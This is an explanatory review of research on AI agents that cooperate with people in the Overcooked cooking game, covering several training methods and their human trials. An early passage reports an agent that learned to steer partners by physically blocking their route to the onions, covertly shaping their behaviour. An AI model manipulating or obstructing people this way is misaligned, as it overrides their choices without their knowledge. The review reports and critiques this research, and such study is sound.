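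Ten people tested the offline agent and three alternatives: a clone, a clone of only the ten best games, and fictitious co-play. They played a combined 30 games per method and layout. Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* reports rounded averages. In the delivery task, teams with the offline agent scored about 220 points, roughly 50% more than teams with the next best agent. In the tomato task, they scored about 165, roughly double the scores of teams with the other agents.

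Hong and colleagues also report that teams earned far more points in the last 100 time steps than in the first 100, which they take as a sign that the person was changing. This is weaker evidence than the scores, because teams always earn fewer points at the start of a game, when they have to fill a pot and wait for the soup to cook before they can deliver anything.

#### Blocking the onions

The second experiment aimed at a longer-lasting change. The researchers collected 20 new games in each of two layouts where players can block each other. One player knew that tomato soups were worth double, and the other knew only that they were missing some information. The agent inferred a short numerical summary of its partner's current strategy from the last few moves and used it to choose its actions. It learned to block a person heading for the onions and to go back to its own work once the person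 seemed to be going for tomatoes instead.

This agent scored much higher (roughly 50%, according to Science News Explores) than an offline agent that looked only at the current situation. It also beat an agent that had the same record of recent moves but had not learned to summarise the partner's strategy. The researchers then paired all the agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions and could not be influenced, and the agents scored about the same. This is good evidence that the extra points came from a change in what people did, because an agent that was just better at cooking would have kept its lead. The same ten people took part in both experiments, so they had practice, and the results may not apply to newcomers.

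Hong and colleagues call this kind of influence a double-edged sword. It can coach the person when the agent knows something they don't, and it can do harm when the agent has the wrong goal. Micah Carroll, who was not involved in the study, told Science News Explores that blocking may be fine in a game but could be dangerous if an AI system cut people off from places or information. He said people might accept an AI that argues for a strategy, but not one that forces it on them. In the tomato task, the person did not know about the bonus, so a helpful partner and an obstructive one would have looked the same to them.

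## Training with a population of artificial partners

Training an agent with a clone requires recordings of people playing, and the agent practises with only one imperfect imitation of a person. Another approach is to give the agent many artificial partners, on the theory that an agent that can work with all of them can probably work with a person too. Carroll and colleagues tried a version of this with three agents that learned together, but those agents failed with people in much the same ways as self-play agents. Strouse and colleagues, at DeepMind, got a much better result by changing how they made the partners.

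### Why agents that train together become alike

In population play, a group of agents learns at the same time. For each game, the training program pairs two of them at random, and both learn from the result. In a group of 32, training raises each agent's average score with the whole group:

(1/32) Σⱼ S(πᵢ, πⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the agent's own policy, and the sum runs over the policies πⱼ of everyone in the group, including itself.

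When 32 agents train by playing with one another, they may end up poorly prepared for unfamiliar partners, because they all gain by becoming more alike. Suppose that 20 of the agents go clockwise in Coordination Ring and 12 go anticlockwise, and that a pair delivers soup only if both go the same way. A clockwise agent then succeeds in about 63% of its games and an anticlockwise agent in about 38%, so training pushes the anticlockwise agents to switch. Each switch further raises the success rate of going clockwise, until nearly all the agents do it and get almost no practice with a partner who goes the other way.

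In a competitive game, a popular strategy can reward agents for playing differently. If most opponents play rock, an agent gains by playing paper. Even in such games, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pick Your Battles*, training every agent against every other may limit variety, because it gives them all the same objective and discourages them from specialising. Their experiments used competitive games, including StarCraft and a variant of rock-paper-scissors, so they are only indirect evidence about cooperative games. Strouse and colleagues cite this argument and conclude that in games with a shared score, population play produces agents not very different from self-play agents.

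The agents don't necessarily become identical. Strouse and colleagues found that population play with 32 agents did significantly better than self-play. They suggest that Carroll's population of three was too small, citing earlier research in which populations of ten or fewer gave poorer and more variable results. Carroll's practice of replacing the worst agent with a copy of the best also directly removes variety.

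### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues avoid this convergence by keeping the partners apart while they learn. Their method, fictitious co-play or FCP, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play. They differ only in their random seed, the number that determines a network's starting parameters.
2. Save a copy, called a checkpoint, of each agent every 10 million time steps. A training run lasts a billion steps, so it leaves 100 checkpoints.
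3. Keep three checkpoints from each run: the untrained agent, the one whose score is closest to half the final score, and the fully trained agent.
4. Freeze these 96 partners so that they no longer learn.
5. Train a new agent with them. Each game pairs it with a partner drawn at random from the 96, and only the new agent learns from the result.

The new agent is a best response to the whole pool, or an approximation to one. If ρᵢₖ is checkpoint k from run i, training looks for the policy π that maximises

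(1/96) Σᵢ Σₖ S(π, ρᵢₖ)

This is almost the same average as in population play, except that the partners ρᵢₖ are fixed. They cannot drift towards the new agent's habits, so the new agent can raise the average only by adjusting to theirs.

The different seeds produce partners with different conventions. Two chefs who meet head-on can both step to their own left or both to their own right, and agents that learned separately may have settled on different sides. The checkpoints add variation in skill, since an untrained partner acts more or less at random and a half-trained one can cook but is slow or unreliable. The new agent also remembers earlier moves in the game, so it can in principle see which way a partner is going and follow. The other agents in the comparison had the same kind of memory, but a self-play agent has little reason to use it to identify its partner.

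Fictitious co-play (FCP) is named after fictitious self-play, in which an agent for a competitive game trains against its own earlier versions so that it doesn't cycle endlessly between strategies. In FCP, the earlier versions stand in for weaker players. They require no extra training, because the self-play runs produce them anyway. But the full method takes 33 runs of a billion steps each, compared with one for a self-play agent.

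Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that an agent trained to maximize its average score across partners can raise that average by improving with easy partners and neglecting difficult ones. For example, a change that adds three deliveries per game with each fully trained partner and loses two with each untrained partner raises the average. Zhao and colleagues therefore pair their agent more often with its most difficult partners.

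### What the seeds and checkpoints contribute

Before recruiting any people, Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with three kinds of artificial partner that were not used in training: a human proxy; a set of 60 self-play agents that varied in seed, network design and amount of training; and a handful of untrained agents, which act at random. Games lasted 540 time steps, and the score was the number of deliveries the team made, averaged over versions of the five standard layouts.

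FCP outperformed self-play, population play and BR-BC, an agent trained with a model cloned from human play, when paired with each of the three kinds of partner. Its lead over BR-BC with the human proxy is the most surprising result, because BR-BC had trained with a similar clone and FCP had not.

The researchers then changed the pool to find out which of its features mattered. One version contained only the 32 fully trained partners. Another kept the earlier checkpoints and also varied the partners' networks, both in width and in whether they had a memory. The last version varied the networks but left out the earlier checkpoints.

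| Test partner | FCP | Fully trained partners only | FCP with varied networks | Varied networks, fully trained only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Random partners | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier checkpoints, deliveries fell by more than half with the human proxy and by almost 90% with random partners. A random partner contributes very little, so an agent that delivers 8.6 soups with one is doing nearly all the cooking, which an agent trained only with experts has never had to do. The random-partner test favours FCP because a third of its training partners also acted at random, but the human-proxy test doesn't give it that advantage. Varying the networks helped only when the earlier checkpoints were missing.

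Leaving out the checkpoints also shrinks the pool from 96 partners to 32, but another experiment suggests that the smaller pool isn't the main problem. When the researchers varied the number of seeds, the agent made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy after training with four seeds, 9.1 with eight, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32. Going up to 128 seeds added almost nothing. The four-seed pool has only 12 partners and at most a few conventions, yet the agent trained with it did far better than one trained with 32 experts. Variation in skill therefore seems to matter much more than the number of seeds, at least with this proxy. The researchers always removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, so the experiments don't separate their effects.

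This fits the view of Gessler and colleagues that most failures in the original kitchens come from unseen situations. A partner that wanders and puts things down in odd places will lead the agent into many positions that two experts would never reach. The result also bears on whether clones help because they resemble people or because they are erratic. FCP's partners were not modelled on anyone, but its agent still did better with the human proxy than BR-BC did.

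Different seeds may also provide less variety than the method assumes. Zhao and colleagues compared videos of five pairs of self-play agents with videos of five pairs that had earned a bonus for behaving differently. The pairs without the bonus followed similar routines, in which one agent passed the onions and then a plate across, the other cooked and delivered the soup, and they repeated this until the game ended.

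### The trial with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then tested the agents with 114 people in the United States. After a tutorial and a solo practice game, each person played 20 one-minute games, four on each layout, with agents in random order. After every two games, they gave their preference and its strength on a five-point scale. They received four dollars plus a bonus of ten cents for every dish served. The average bonus was $6.74, or a little over three dishes per game.

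Teams with FCP delivered significantly more soups than teams with BR-BC, population play or self-play (p < .001 for each), and FCP roughly matched or beat the others on every layout. It also beat the version trained only with experts by a wide margin, so training with the checkpoints helped with people as well as with the proxy. BR-BC beat self-play, as it had in Carroll's trial. The statistical analysis accounted for each person playing many games.

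#### What people preferred

People also preferred FCP to every other agent, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on scores.

| Comparison | Deliveries | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| FCP and self-play | FCP higher, p < .001 | FCP, p < .001 |
| FCP and population play | FCP higher, p < .001 | FCP, p = .011 |
| FCP and BR-BC | FCP higher, p < .001 | FCP, p = .047 |
| FCP and FCP with fully trained partners only | FCP higher, p < .001 | FCP, p = .003 |
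| BR-BC and population play | No significant difference | BR-BC, p = .003 |

The preference for FCP over BR-BC is only just significant at the usual threshold of .05. Making four such comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck, and a simple correction for this would lower the threshold to .0125. The preference over BR-BC would then not be significant, although the other three would be. On Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, people sometimes preferred other agents to FCP.

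The last row of the table is an exception to the usual pattern in Overcooked, where people tend to like the agent that scores well. BR-BC and population play did not differ significantly in deliveries, yet people clearly preferred BR-BC, a preference that measuring only deliveries would have missed. The trial doesn't establish why they preferred it. BR-BC may have been easier to work with because it had trained with an imitation of a person, or people may have had to adapt less to get the same score.

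#### Movement and pots

The researchers looked through the game logs for differences that might explain these results. They first measured how much of the time each player moved, reasoning that a player who moves more probably gets stuck less. FCP moved on 35% of time steps, more than any other agent, and it moved the most on every layout except Forced Coordination. This measure is indirect, because an agent that wanders aimlessly also moves a lot, but the result fits one participant's comment that some partners seemed to "get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

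People rarely moved. In self-play and population play, agents seldom encounter a partner who stands still, at least after the agents have learned to cook. Training with BR-BC's clone or FCP's weaker partners does give them that experience.

The researchers also compared how often each player used each pot in two-pot layouts. They took the difference between the pots' shares of use, so 0 means equal use and 1 means that the player used only one pot. People averaged 0.14 and FCP averaged 0.11, or roughly a 55–45 split. The other agents strongly favoured one pot, as Carroll's self-play agents had. FCP's nearly even split shows that it could use both pots, but not that it chose the pot its partner needed at that moment.

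Participants also commented on how the work was divided. One found it most efficient when the partner took one job, such as filling the pot, and left the serving to the participant. Another, who moved more slowly than the agents, preferred partners that accepted tomatoes and plates handed to them. It is unclear from the comments which agents the participants meant.

### Whether human data is unnecessary

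*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* shows that an agent can become a good partner in these kitchens without learning from human games. This is useful because recording people is expensive and can raise privacy concerns. The study is weaker evidence that human data has nothing to add, partly because the clone used for comparison was trained on so little of it.

#### How much data the clones had

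Strouse and colleagues list the amount of data as one difference between the two studies, with 12,000 time steps per layout for their clones and 18,000 for Carroll's. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 12,000 includes a separate step for each player, while the 18,000 includes only one step for each moment of a game, even though both players act in it.

| Per layout | 2019 study | 2021 study |
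|---|---|---|
| Games between two people | 12 to 17 | 5 |
| Time steps of play | About 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Examples of a person's action | About 36,000 | 12,000 |

The later clones therefore had about a third as much data. Both studies also split the data between a training clone and a human proxy, which left the 2021 training clone with about 6,000 examples per layout. Strouse and colleagues saw no noticeable drop in their clones' performance, and they didn't need the rule that makes a stuck clone move at random. The smaller dataset may not have hurt BR-BC much, but they did not test whether more data would have improved it.

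BR-BC trained with one human-like partner and FCP with 96 artificial ones, so the comparison also changes both the number and the kind of partner. FCP may have won because it had more partners, whether or not they came from human data. Carroll and colleagues had suggested putting several human models into a population, and argued that the models need not be accurate as long as together they cover the range of human behaviour. Knott and colleagues later found that training with several clones made agents more robust with unfamiliar artificial partners. Strouse and colleagues suggest testing this combination with people.

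Human data also played a small part in developing FCP, although FCP never learned from it. The researchers used the tests with artificial partners to decide which agents to try with people, and they chose 32 seeds after measuring deliveries with the human proxy, which was built from human games.

#### A later comparison with more human data

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches again and got the opposite result. Eighty people played one-minute games in Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a harder version in which players can make onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The clones were trained on about 18,000 time steps of human play in Counter Circuit and 15,000 in Multi-strategy Counter, roughly three times as much per layout as in 2021.

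| Agent | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| BR-BC | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues' population method | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generated partners, using artificial and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

BR-BC scored about twice as much as FCP in one layout and about two and a half times as much in the other. One participant wrote that FCP "got in the way and didn't help at all". The FCP agent in this trial had a smaller pool, with eight seeds and 24 partners. The smaller pool probably explains only part of the gap, since cutting the seeds from 32 to eight in the 2021 experiments reduced deliveries with the human proxy by about 14%. But that figure is an average across all five layouts, and a small pool may matter more in difficult ones. The two teams also used different learning algorithms and amounts of training.

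In Counter Circuit, Zhao and colleagues' method scored well above BR-BC without using any human data, so these results don't show that human data is essential. But the best agent in both layouts used data from both humans and artificial agents. Liang and colleagues trained a model on games between artificial agents to generate new partners with different styles, then used a small number of human games to steer it towards the styles people use. An agent trained with these partners clearly beat Zhao and colleagues' method in both layouts. It also beat BR-BC in Counter Circuit, but its lead over BR-BC in the harder layout was not statistically significant.

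#### Partners missing from the pool

Human data can help by supplying kinds of partner that self-play doesn't produce. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with partners that do only part of the job. FCP agents concentrated on plating soup and did little when the partner was already doing that, even though someone still had to fetch the onions. With a partner that filled and started the pots but never served, FCP delivered 3.0 soups per game, compared with 5.6 for self-play and 8.1 for the study's new method. This is probably because every fully trained partner in FCP's pool learned to make soup with its own copy, and none learned to specialise in one job and leave the rest to someone else, as a person might.

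Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of partners. Ten choices with two options each already produce 1,024 combinations of habits. Gessler and colleagues tested FCP agents in six kitchen layouts where one chef could not see the recipe. With unfamiliar partners, the agents averaged between 1 and 46 points, better than self-play in four layouts and worse in the other two. Self-play agents paired with their own copies scored far higher, earning 145 to 194 points in the layouts where Gessler and colleagues report that score. They used a fairly small population to train the FCP agents and suggest that a larger one might help. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that FCP learned to adapt to different partners on one map but failed at similar tasks when the map changed slightly.

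Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2019 study, describes a choice between training an agent for the actual task and training a more robust agent on a broader task that should include it. He points out in his *Alignment Newsletter* that FCP will not learn the quirks of human play, which an agent trained with a human model could in theory use to work more efficiently. He also suggests combining the two approaches by training broadly first and then adjusting the agent to people.

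#### When people want something else

FCP also needs a reward that the researchers can specify in advance. This is simple in Overcooked, where the aim is to deliver soup. The researchers gave the agents 20 points for each delivery and, to help them learn, one point for each tomato put in a pot. They also paid participants for each dish, so people and agents had much the same goal. A person cooking for fun might prefer to experiment, take turns or do a particular job, and FCP's training would not prepare an agent to recognize or accommodate those preferences. Strouse and colleagues accept that their method may produce poor partners if the reward is a poor match for how people approach a task.

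BR-BC has part of the same problem, because its reinforcement learning also maximises points. The agent can learn from the clone what people tend to do, including habits that earn nothing, but it still works around those habits to deliver more soup. To learn what people want from a partner, an agent would need other information, such as their ratings or stated preferences. Strouse and colleagues suggest using preference data to adjust and select agents before people rely on them.

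## Partners with other goals, agents that adapt, and training across many kitchens

Some partners in a fictitious co-play pool are incompetent, but all were trained for the same goal, to deliver as much soup as possible. Later researchers have varied the partners' goals and conventions, trained agents with the partners they perform worst with, built agents that identify their partner during the game, and used many kitchens instead of one. Most of them still build a pool of partners, freeze it and train a new agent with it.

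Most of their trials also include maximum-entropy population training, the method of Zhao and colleagues, as a rival. It gives the partners a bonus for varied behaviour while they learn. If π̄(a | s) is the average probability that the partners give to action a in situation s, the bonus is the entropy of that average:

H(π̄) = −Σₐ π̄(a | s) log π̄(a | s)

Two partners earn a bonus of 0.69 if one always goes left and the other always right. They earn the same bonus if each picks a direction by coin toss, so a high bonus can reflect randomness as well as different habits. Zhang and colleagues trained eight partners with this method and measured their variety after removing each partner's own randomness. Averaged over the five original layouts, the partners were slightly more varied than those trained with fictitious co-play (0.336 against 0.309). But in Forced Coordination they were less varied,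 and two of them behaved almost identically.

### Partners who want tomato soup

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* introduces a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is more efficient. When the researchers trained a fictitious co-play pool there, all the partners learned to cook only onion soup, so the final agent never practised with one that used tomatoes. If a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions to the pot, which made the soup worthless.

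The researchers' remedy, hidden-utility self-play, trains agents in pairs with different rewards. One agent earns the game's ordinary points. The other earns a hidden reward:

R(s, a₁, a₂) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(s, a₁, a₂)

Each φₖ records whether a particular event has happened, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup. The weight wₖ sets how much this partner likes or dislikes the event. The method has four steps:

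1. Draw many sets of weights at random and train a pair of agents for each.
2. Keep the partners with hidden rewards whose event counts differ most, because many sets of weights lead to the same behaviour.
3. Add maximum-entropy partners that earn ordinary points, so that they make up half of a pool of 36.
4. Train the final agent with this pool to earn ordinary points.

The researchers prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium. This gives little practical assurance, because a reward of zero for everything already makes every way of playing equally good. The approach depends on whether a short list of events, which the researchers have to write themselves, can describe people's preferences. A list of pickups and deliveries would leave out a person's dislike of working close to their partner.

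In Distant Tomato, the new agent averaged 278 points with a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes in pots, while three rival agents averaged between 16 and 23. The script was not in the training pool, but it has the kind of strong preference that the method prepares the agent for. With clones of human players in three of the original layouts, the advantage almost disappeared. The new agent led in Asymmetric Advantages, by 300 points to 292 from one starting position, and roughly matched the best rival in the other two layouts.

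#### What the 60 volunteers did

The researchers split their 60 volunteers into five groups, one per layout, so the results for each layout come from about a dozen people. During free play, the volunteers clearly considered the hidden-utility agent the most helpful. When they later tried for high scores, it did about as well as the other agents in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring and significantly better in Counter Circuit, where it passed more onions over the counter.

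In Distant Tomato, only the hidden-utility agent added tomatoes to a pot someone had started filling with them, on average 1.4 times per game. It also put the wrong ingredient in such pots about half as often as the other agents did. Preparing for tomatoes did little to lower its score when people preferred onions. Those teams averaged 340 points, compared with 325 to 344 for teams with the other agents.

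The largest gain in score came in the Many Orders kitchen, where teams with the hidden-utility agent averaged 383 points and the other teams averaged 317 to 324. The agent collected 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, which the other agents mostly neglected. Using all three pots is efficient, so this gain doesn't depend on a partner having unusual preferences. Training partners with unusual preferences may also help by leading the agent into situations that efficient partners never create, as the half-trained partners in fictitious co-play do.

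### Partners with incompatible conventions

Two chefs can walk different routes and still divide the work in the same way. A method that rewards different actions treats them as different partners, although an agent that can work with one can probably work with the other. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* instead measures difference by how well agents from separate teams score together. If they score well, their conventions don't conflict.

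The method, CoMeDi, trains its partners one after another. The name stands for "Cross-play optimized, Mixed-play enforced Diversity". Each new partner π minimises the loss

L(π) = −S(π, π) + α S(π, π*) − β M(π, π*)

The first term rewards the new partner for scoring high with a copy of itself. The second penalizes it for playing well with π*, the earlier partner it plays best with. Without the third term, the new partner can satisfy the first two by cheating.

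In what the researchers call a handshake, a new chef starts the game by putting a plate in a strange place. Its own copy picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. An unfamiliar partner leaves the plate alone, so the new chef stops working and the team scores badly. The low score makes the new chef's convention look incompatible with the old one's, but both chefs may cook in exactly the same way.

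The third term, mixed-play, removes the incentive to stop working. For a random length of time at the start of a game, each player's moves come from a mixture of the new partner and the old one, and points don't count. The new partner then takes over both chefs without any signal, and points start to count. An agent can no longer tell from a failed handshake whether the game rewards a high score or a low one, so it risks losing points if it stops working.

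The researchers tested this in a small game in which two players stand on a line of five spaces. Both must move on each turn, and they earn a point for landing on the same space. Without mixed-play, 16% of the games between old and new partners ended with a large penalty because a player stepped off the line. With β = 0.5, this never happened, and two copies of the new partner achieved a perfect score. With β = 1, the new partner coordinated perfectly with the old one in 24% of games, so the two conventions were no longer very different.

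For Overcooked, the researchers trained eight partners, then trained a final agent by combining self-play with imitation of all eight. This agent has no memory of earlier moves.

#### The trial with 25 people

Each of 25 people played two 40-second games with four agents, first in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. The table gives the average number of soups delivered.

| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
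|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| Pool with varied actions | 3.36 | 2.24 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi beat every other agent in both kitchens (p < .001). The last two rows differ only in mixed-play, so they are good evidence that preventing handshakes makes an agent better with people. The trial didn't include fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training or any agent trained with a human clone, so it shows less about how CoMeDi compares with other strong methods.

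A human expert averaged 3.25 soups in Coordination Ring, significantly fewer than CoMeDi (p = .045). But there was only one expert, whose eight partners were different people from the 25 online participants. The result therefore only weakly supports the researchers' claim that CoMeDi surpasses human-level performance.

The researchers also estimated which of the eight conventions people followed in Coordination Ring. Twenty of the 25 people were closest to the first convention, which the self-play agent uses, yet that agent scored worst. Nobody kept to one convention throughout. Knowing the most common convention apparently helped less than being able to respond when someone departed from it.

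CoMeDi had the best ratings on every questionnaire item. One person called it "GODLIKE", while another wrote that "sometimes you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while". The researchers attributed these breaks to the agent's lack of memory, since it can't tell that the team has settled into a routine.

### Concentrating on failed partnerships

*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* describes Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE), which, like Zhao and colleagues' method, tries to stop an agent from neglecting difficult partners. COLE keeps measuring which agents in a growing pool are hard to work with and trains its newest agent mostly with those.

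In each round, it pairs all the agents in the pool and records their scores. It then estimates how much each agent contributes to cooperation, using a quantity called the Shapley value. Suppose that agents join a group one at a time in random order, and that each is credited with the amount by which its arrival raises the group's value. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. COLE approximates this average from a sample of orders, then turns the values round so that the worst cooperators get the highest probabilities, φ. The new agent maximises

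E[S(π, ρ)] + α S(π, π), where ρ is drawn from φ

It then joins the pool, and the next round begins. COLE also returns to partners it has seldom used, so that a few difficult ones don't take up all the training.

The second term, the agent's score with a copy of itself, keeps the agent competent with good partners. A version trained without this term spent about 11 seconds blocking a skilled partner who was carrying a plate to the pot. The agent was also trying to get a plate, and hadn't learned to let the other chef finish first. The researchers settled on one part self-play to three parts difficult partners.

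#### Comparing COLE with one rival at a time

The researchers recruited 148 people and excluded 18 for problems such as incomplete questionnaires, leaving 130. Each person played one-minute games in all five original layouts, once with COLE and once with a randomly assigned rival. This allows direct comparisons between COLE and each rival, based on roughly 30 people each, but not between the rivals.

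At the end, participants compared their two partners on three seven-point scales. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 favours COLE.

| Question | Self-play | Population-based training | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cooperated more fluently? | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Which did you prefer? | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
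| Which did you understand better? | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

These figures measure the average strength of preference, not the share of people who preferred COLE. On average, people preferred COLE in every comparison, though only moderately over the maximum-entropy agent. COLE also had the highest scores and ratings in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, all the agents except self-play did about equally well.

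Coordination Ring was the exception, with the maximum-entropy agent getting slightly better scores and ratings than COLE. The maximum-entropy agent followed a steady anticlockwise route, which people quickly learned and planned around. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which made it harder to predict and led to more conflicts.

The researchers call the rival's good ratings a misconception, because people credited the agent with teamwork when the people themselves were adapting to it. But its teams scored slightly more points, so its predictability did help. An agent that adjusts to a person who is trying to adjust to it can make coordination harder, just as two people in a corridor can keep stepping to the same side. A fixed route avoids this if the partner can learn it, but a human proxy can't learn.

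### Generated partners and an adversary

A pool of 36 partners still has only 36 members. Liang and colleagues, whose agent with generated partners did best in the trial described earlier, used a pool to train a model that can produce new ones. Their method, GAMMA, relies on a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress data and reconstruct it. The encoder turns a recorded game τ into a short list of numbers, z, that summarises a player's style. The decoder takes z and the game so far and predicts the player's next action. Training maximises

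E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, τ₀…ₜ₋₁)] − β KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first part rewards the decoder for predicting the recorded actions. The second keeps q, the encoder's distribution over styles, close to a standard normal distribution, so researchers can draw a random z from the standard normal and give it to the decoder to get a plausible partner. That partner may combine styles from several members of the original pool.

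Drawing z at random ignores what the agent has already learned. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) add an adversary, a second learning program that chooses z to produce partners the agent struggles with. They call the method GOAT, for Generative Online Adversarial Training.

An adversary that simply looks for the lowest team score would choose partners who refuse to work. Chaudhary and colleagues instead train it to maximise regret:

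Regret(ρ, π) = S(ρ, ρ) − S(ρ, π)

Here ρ is the generated partner and π is the agent in training. Suppose one partner earns 200 points with a copy of itself and 80 with the agent, while another stands in a corner and earns 0 with a copy of itself and 60 with the agent. An adversary that minimizes the score chooses the idle partner, because 60 is less than 80. An adversary that maximizes regret chooses the competent partner, whose regret is 200 − 80 = 120, compared with 0 − 60 = −60 for the idle one. The agent then practises with a partner that can cook but whose way of cooking it hasn't learned.

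The decoder stays frozen, so the adversary can choose among styles but can't train a partner to sabotage unfamiliar teammates. This prevents handshakes, as CoMeDi's mixed-play does by a different method. When Chaudhary and colleagues had the adversary minimise the score instead, it kept choosing from one group of poor partners, and the resulting agent did worse with a human proxy.

#### The trial with 40 people

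Forty people each played six rounds, each with a different agent, in Counter Circuit or the harder Multi-strategy Counter. In the harder kitchen, teams with GOAT scored 38% more than teams with the best earlier method. In Counter Circuit, GOAT beat three of the other agents but did not differ significantly from GAMMA (p = .35) or maximum-entropy training (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that the best agents already score close to the maximum there.

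The reported p-values for the harder kitchen are not credible. The value for GOAT against CoMeDi is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰. With at most 40 games per agent, a value that small would require the average scores to be hundreds of standard deviations apart. The test probably treated many related measurements as independent. The 38% gain is large enough to take seriously, but its uncertainty is unknown.

The comparison with GAMMA is otherwise fairly direct, since both agents trained with partners from the same kind of generator and differed in how those partners were chosen. However, the GAMMA agent in this trial learned only from artificial games, unlike the best version in Liang and colleagues' own trial. People found GOAT more adaptable in the harder kitchen but about as frustrating as the other agents.

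### Identifying the partner during the game

An agent with a memory can in principle infer what kind of partner it has, but under the methods above it must learn how to do this on its own. TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, makes identifying the partner's type a separate step. It also begins with a variational autoencoder trained on artificial games. It then groups the styles the encoder finds into types (11 in one kitchen) and trains an agent with partners of each type. During training, the agent receives its partner's type and learns adjustments that make some actions more likely and others less likely.

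With a person, the agent has to infer the type. It starts by giving each of the K types an equal weight. At every step, each type predicts the partner's next action, and the agent updates the weights in two stages:

w̃ₖ ∝ wₖ exp(−η ℓₖ), where ℓₖ = −log p(a | zₖ, s)

new wₖ = (1 − α) w̃ₖ + α / K

The first stage lowers the weight of types that were unlikely to take the action the partner took. The second spreads part of the weight equally across all types. The agent then uses the strategy it learned for the type with the highest weight.

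Returning some weight lets the agent revise its estimate of the partner's type. The researchers set η to 0.2. Suppose one type gives the partner's actions a probability of 0.8 at each step and another gives them 0.1. With the first stage alone, the better-fitting type's weight would be 64 times the other's after ten steps and about 10¹⁸ times after 100. If the person then switched strategy, the agent would need about 100 steps of contrary evidence to make the two weights equal again. With α = 0.4 and 11 types, every type keeps at least 3.6% of the weight, so a few steps can be enough. When the researchers replaced an artificial partner halfway through a game, an agent without the second stage did not detect the change and earned less in the second half.

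#### The trial with four-minute games

The researchers used a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes, three kinds of cooking station, time limits on orders and bonuses for fast delivery. Each of the 119 participants played in one of three kitchens, with one four-minute game with each of three agents. The baselines were GAMMA and a plain best response to the pool.

All three agents drew on the same 24 partners, which makes this one of the more controlled comparisons. The difference between TALENTS and the plain best response therefore comes from how each agent used those partners. The partners had received extra rewards or penalties for events such as washing plates or picking up mushrooms, much as in hidden-utility self-play.

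Teams with TALENTS scored significantly more than teams with either rival (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003 for the overall difference). Participants also rated TALENTS significantly higher than the plain best response for fluency (p = .02 overall) and trust (p = .04 overall), but the researchers report no such advantage over GAMMA. The trial is therefore better evidence for higher scores than for greater trust. After the researchers excluded inactive players and anyone who failed attention checks, about 86 people remained for the scores but only about 64 for the ratings, judging by the reported statistics.

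In tests with artificial partners, TALENTS averaged 606 points, E3T 549, and GAMMA 374. E3T, a self-play method that predicts its partner's actions, was the closest competitor, but the human trial did not include it. In Forced Coordination, TALENTS did worse than the plain best response when paired with artificial partners. The researchers think it spent too much training time with poor partners, who make it almost impossible to earn points in a divided kitchen.

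Another limitation is the difference in speed between people and agents. The game runs at ten steps per second, but people take only three or four actions per second. The researchers slowed the agents to match, which makes the partnership fairer but may interfere with the plans the agents learned at full speed.

### Training across many kitchens

All these agents learn one kitchen at a time. Cross-environment cooperation, a 2025 method, keeps ordinary self-play and changes the kitchen instead. A program generates new layouts by moving the onions, pots and serving areas. If S(π, π; m) is the agent's self-play score in kitchen m, training maximises the average over kitchens:

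J(π) = Eₘ[S(π, π; m)]

A routine such as "always use the top pot" won't work in every kitchen, so an agent trained across many kitchens has to learn how to cook rather than memorize one route. But its training partner is still a copy of itself, and it may learn arbitrary habits. In Coordination Ring, Zhang and colleagues found that some agents trained this way carried an onion clockwise from the bottom left corner, while others carried it anticlockwise.

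The habits did more harm in a simpler game, where two players must meet at one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with cross-environment cooperation did well when the goals moved but worse when the partner was new. With new goals and a new partner, they scored about half as much as agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' own method, Cross Environment Co-Play.

Cross Environment Co-Play varies both the kitchen and the partner. It first trains six partners by self-play across many kitchens and keeps early, middle and late versions of each, as in fictitious co-play. It then trains a new agent with these 18 partners, again across many kitchens:

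J(π) = Eₘ,ᵨ[S(π, ρ; m)]

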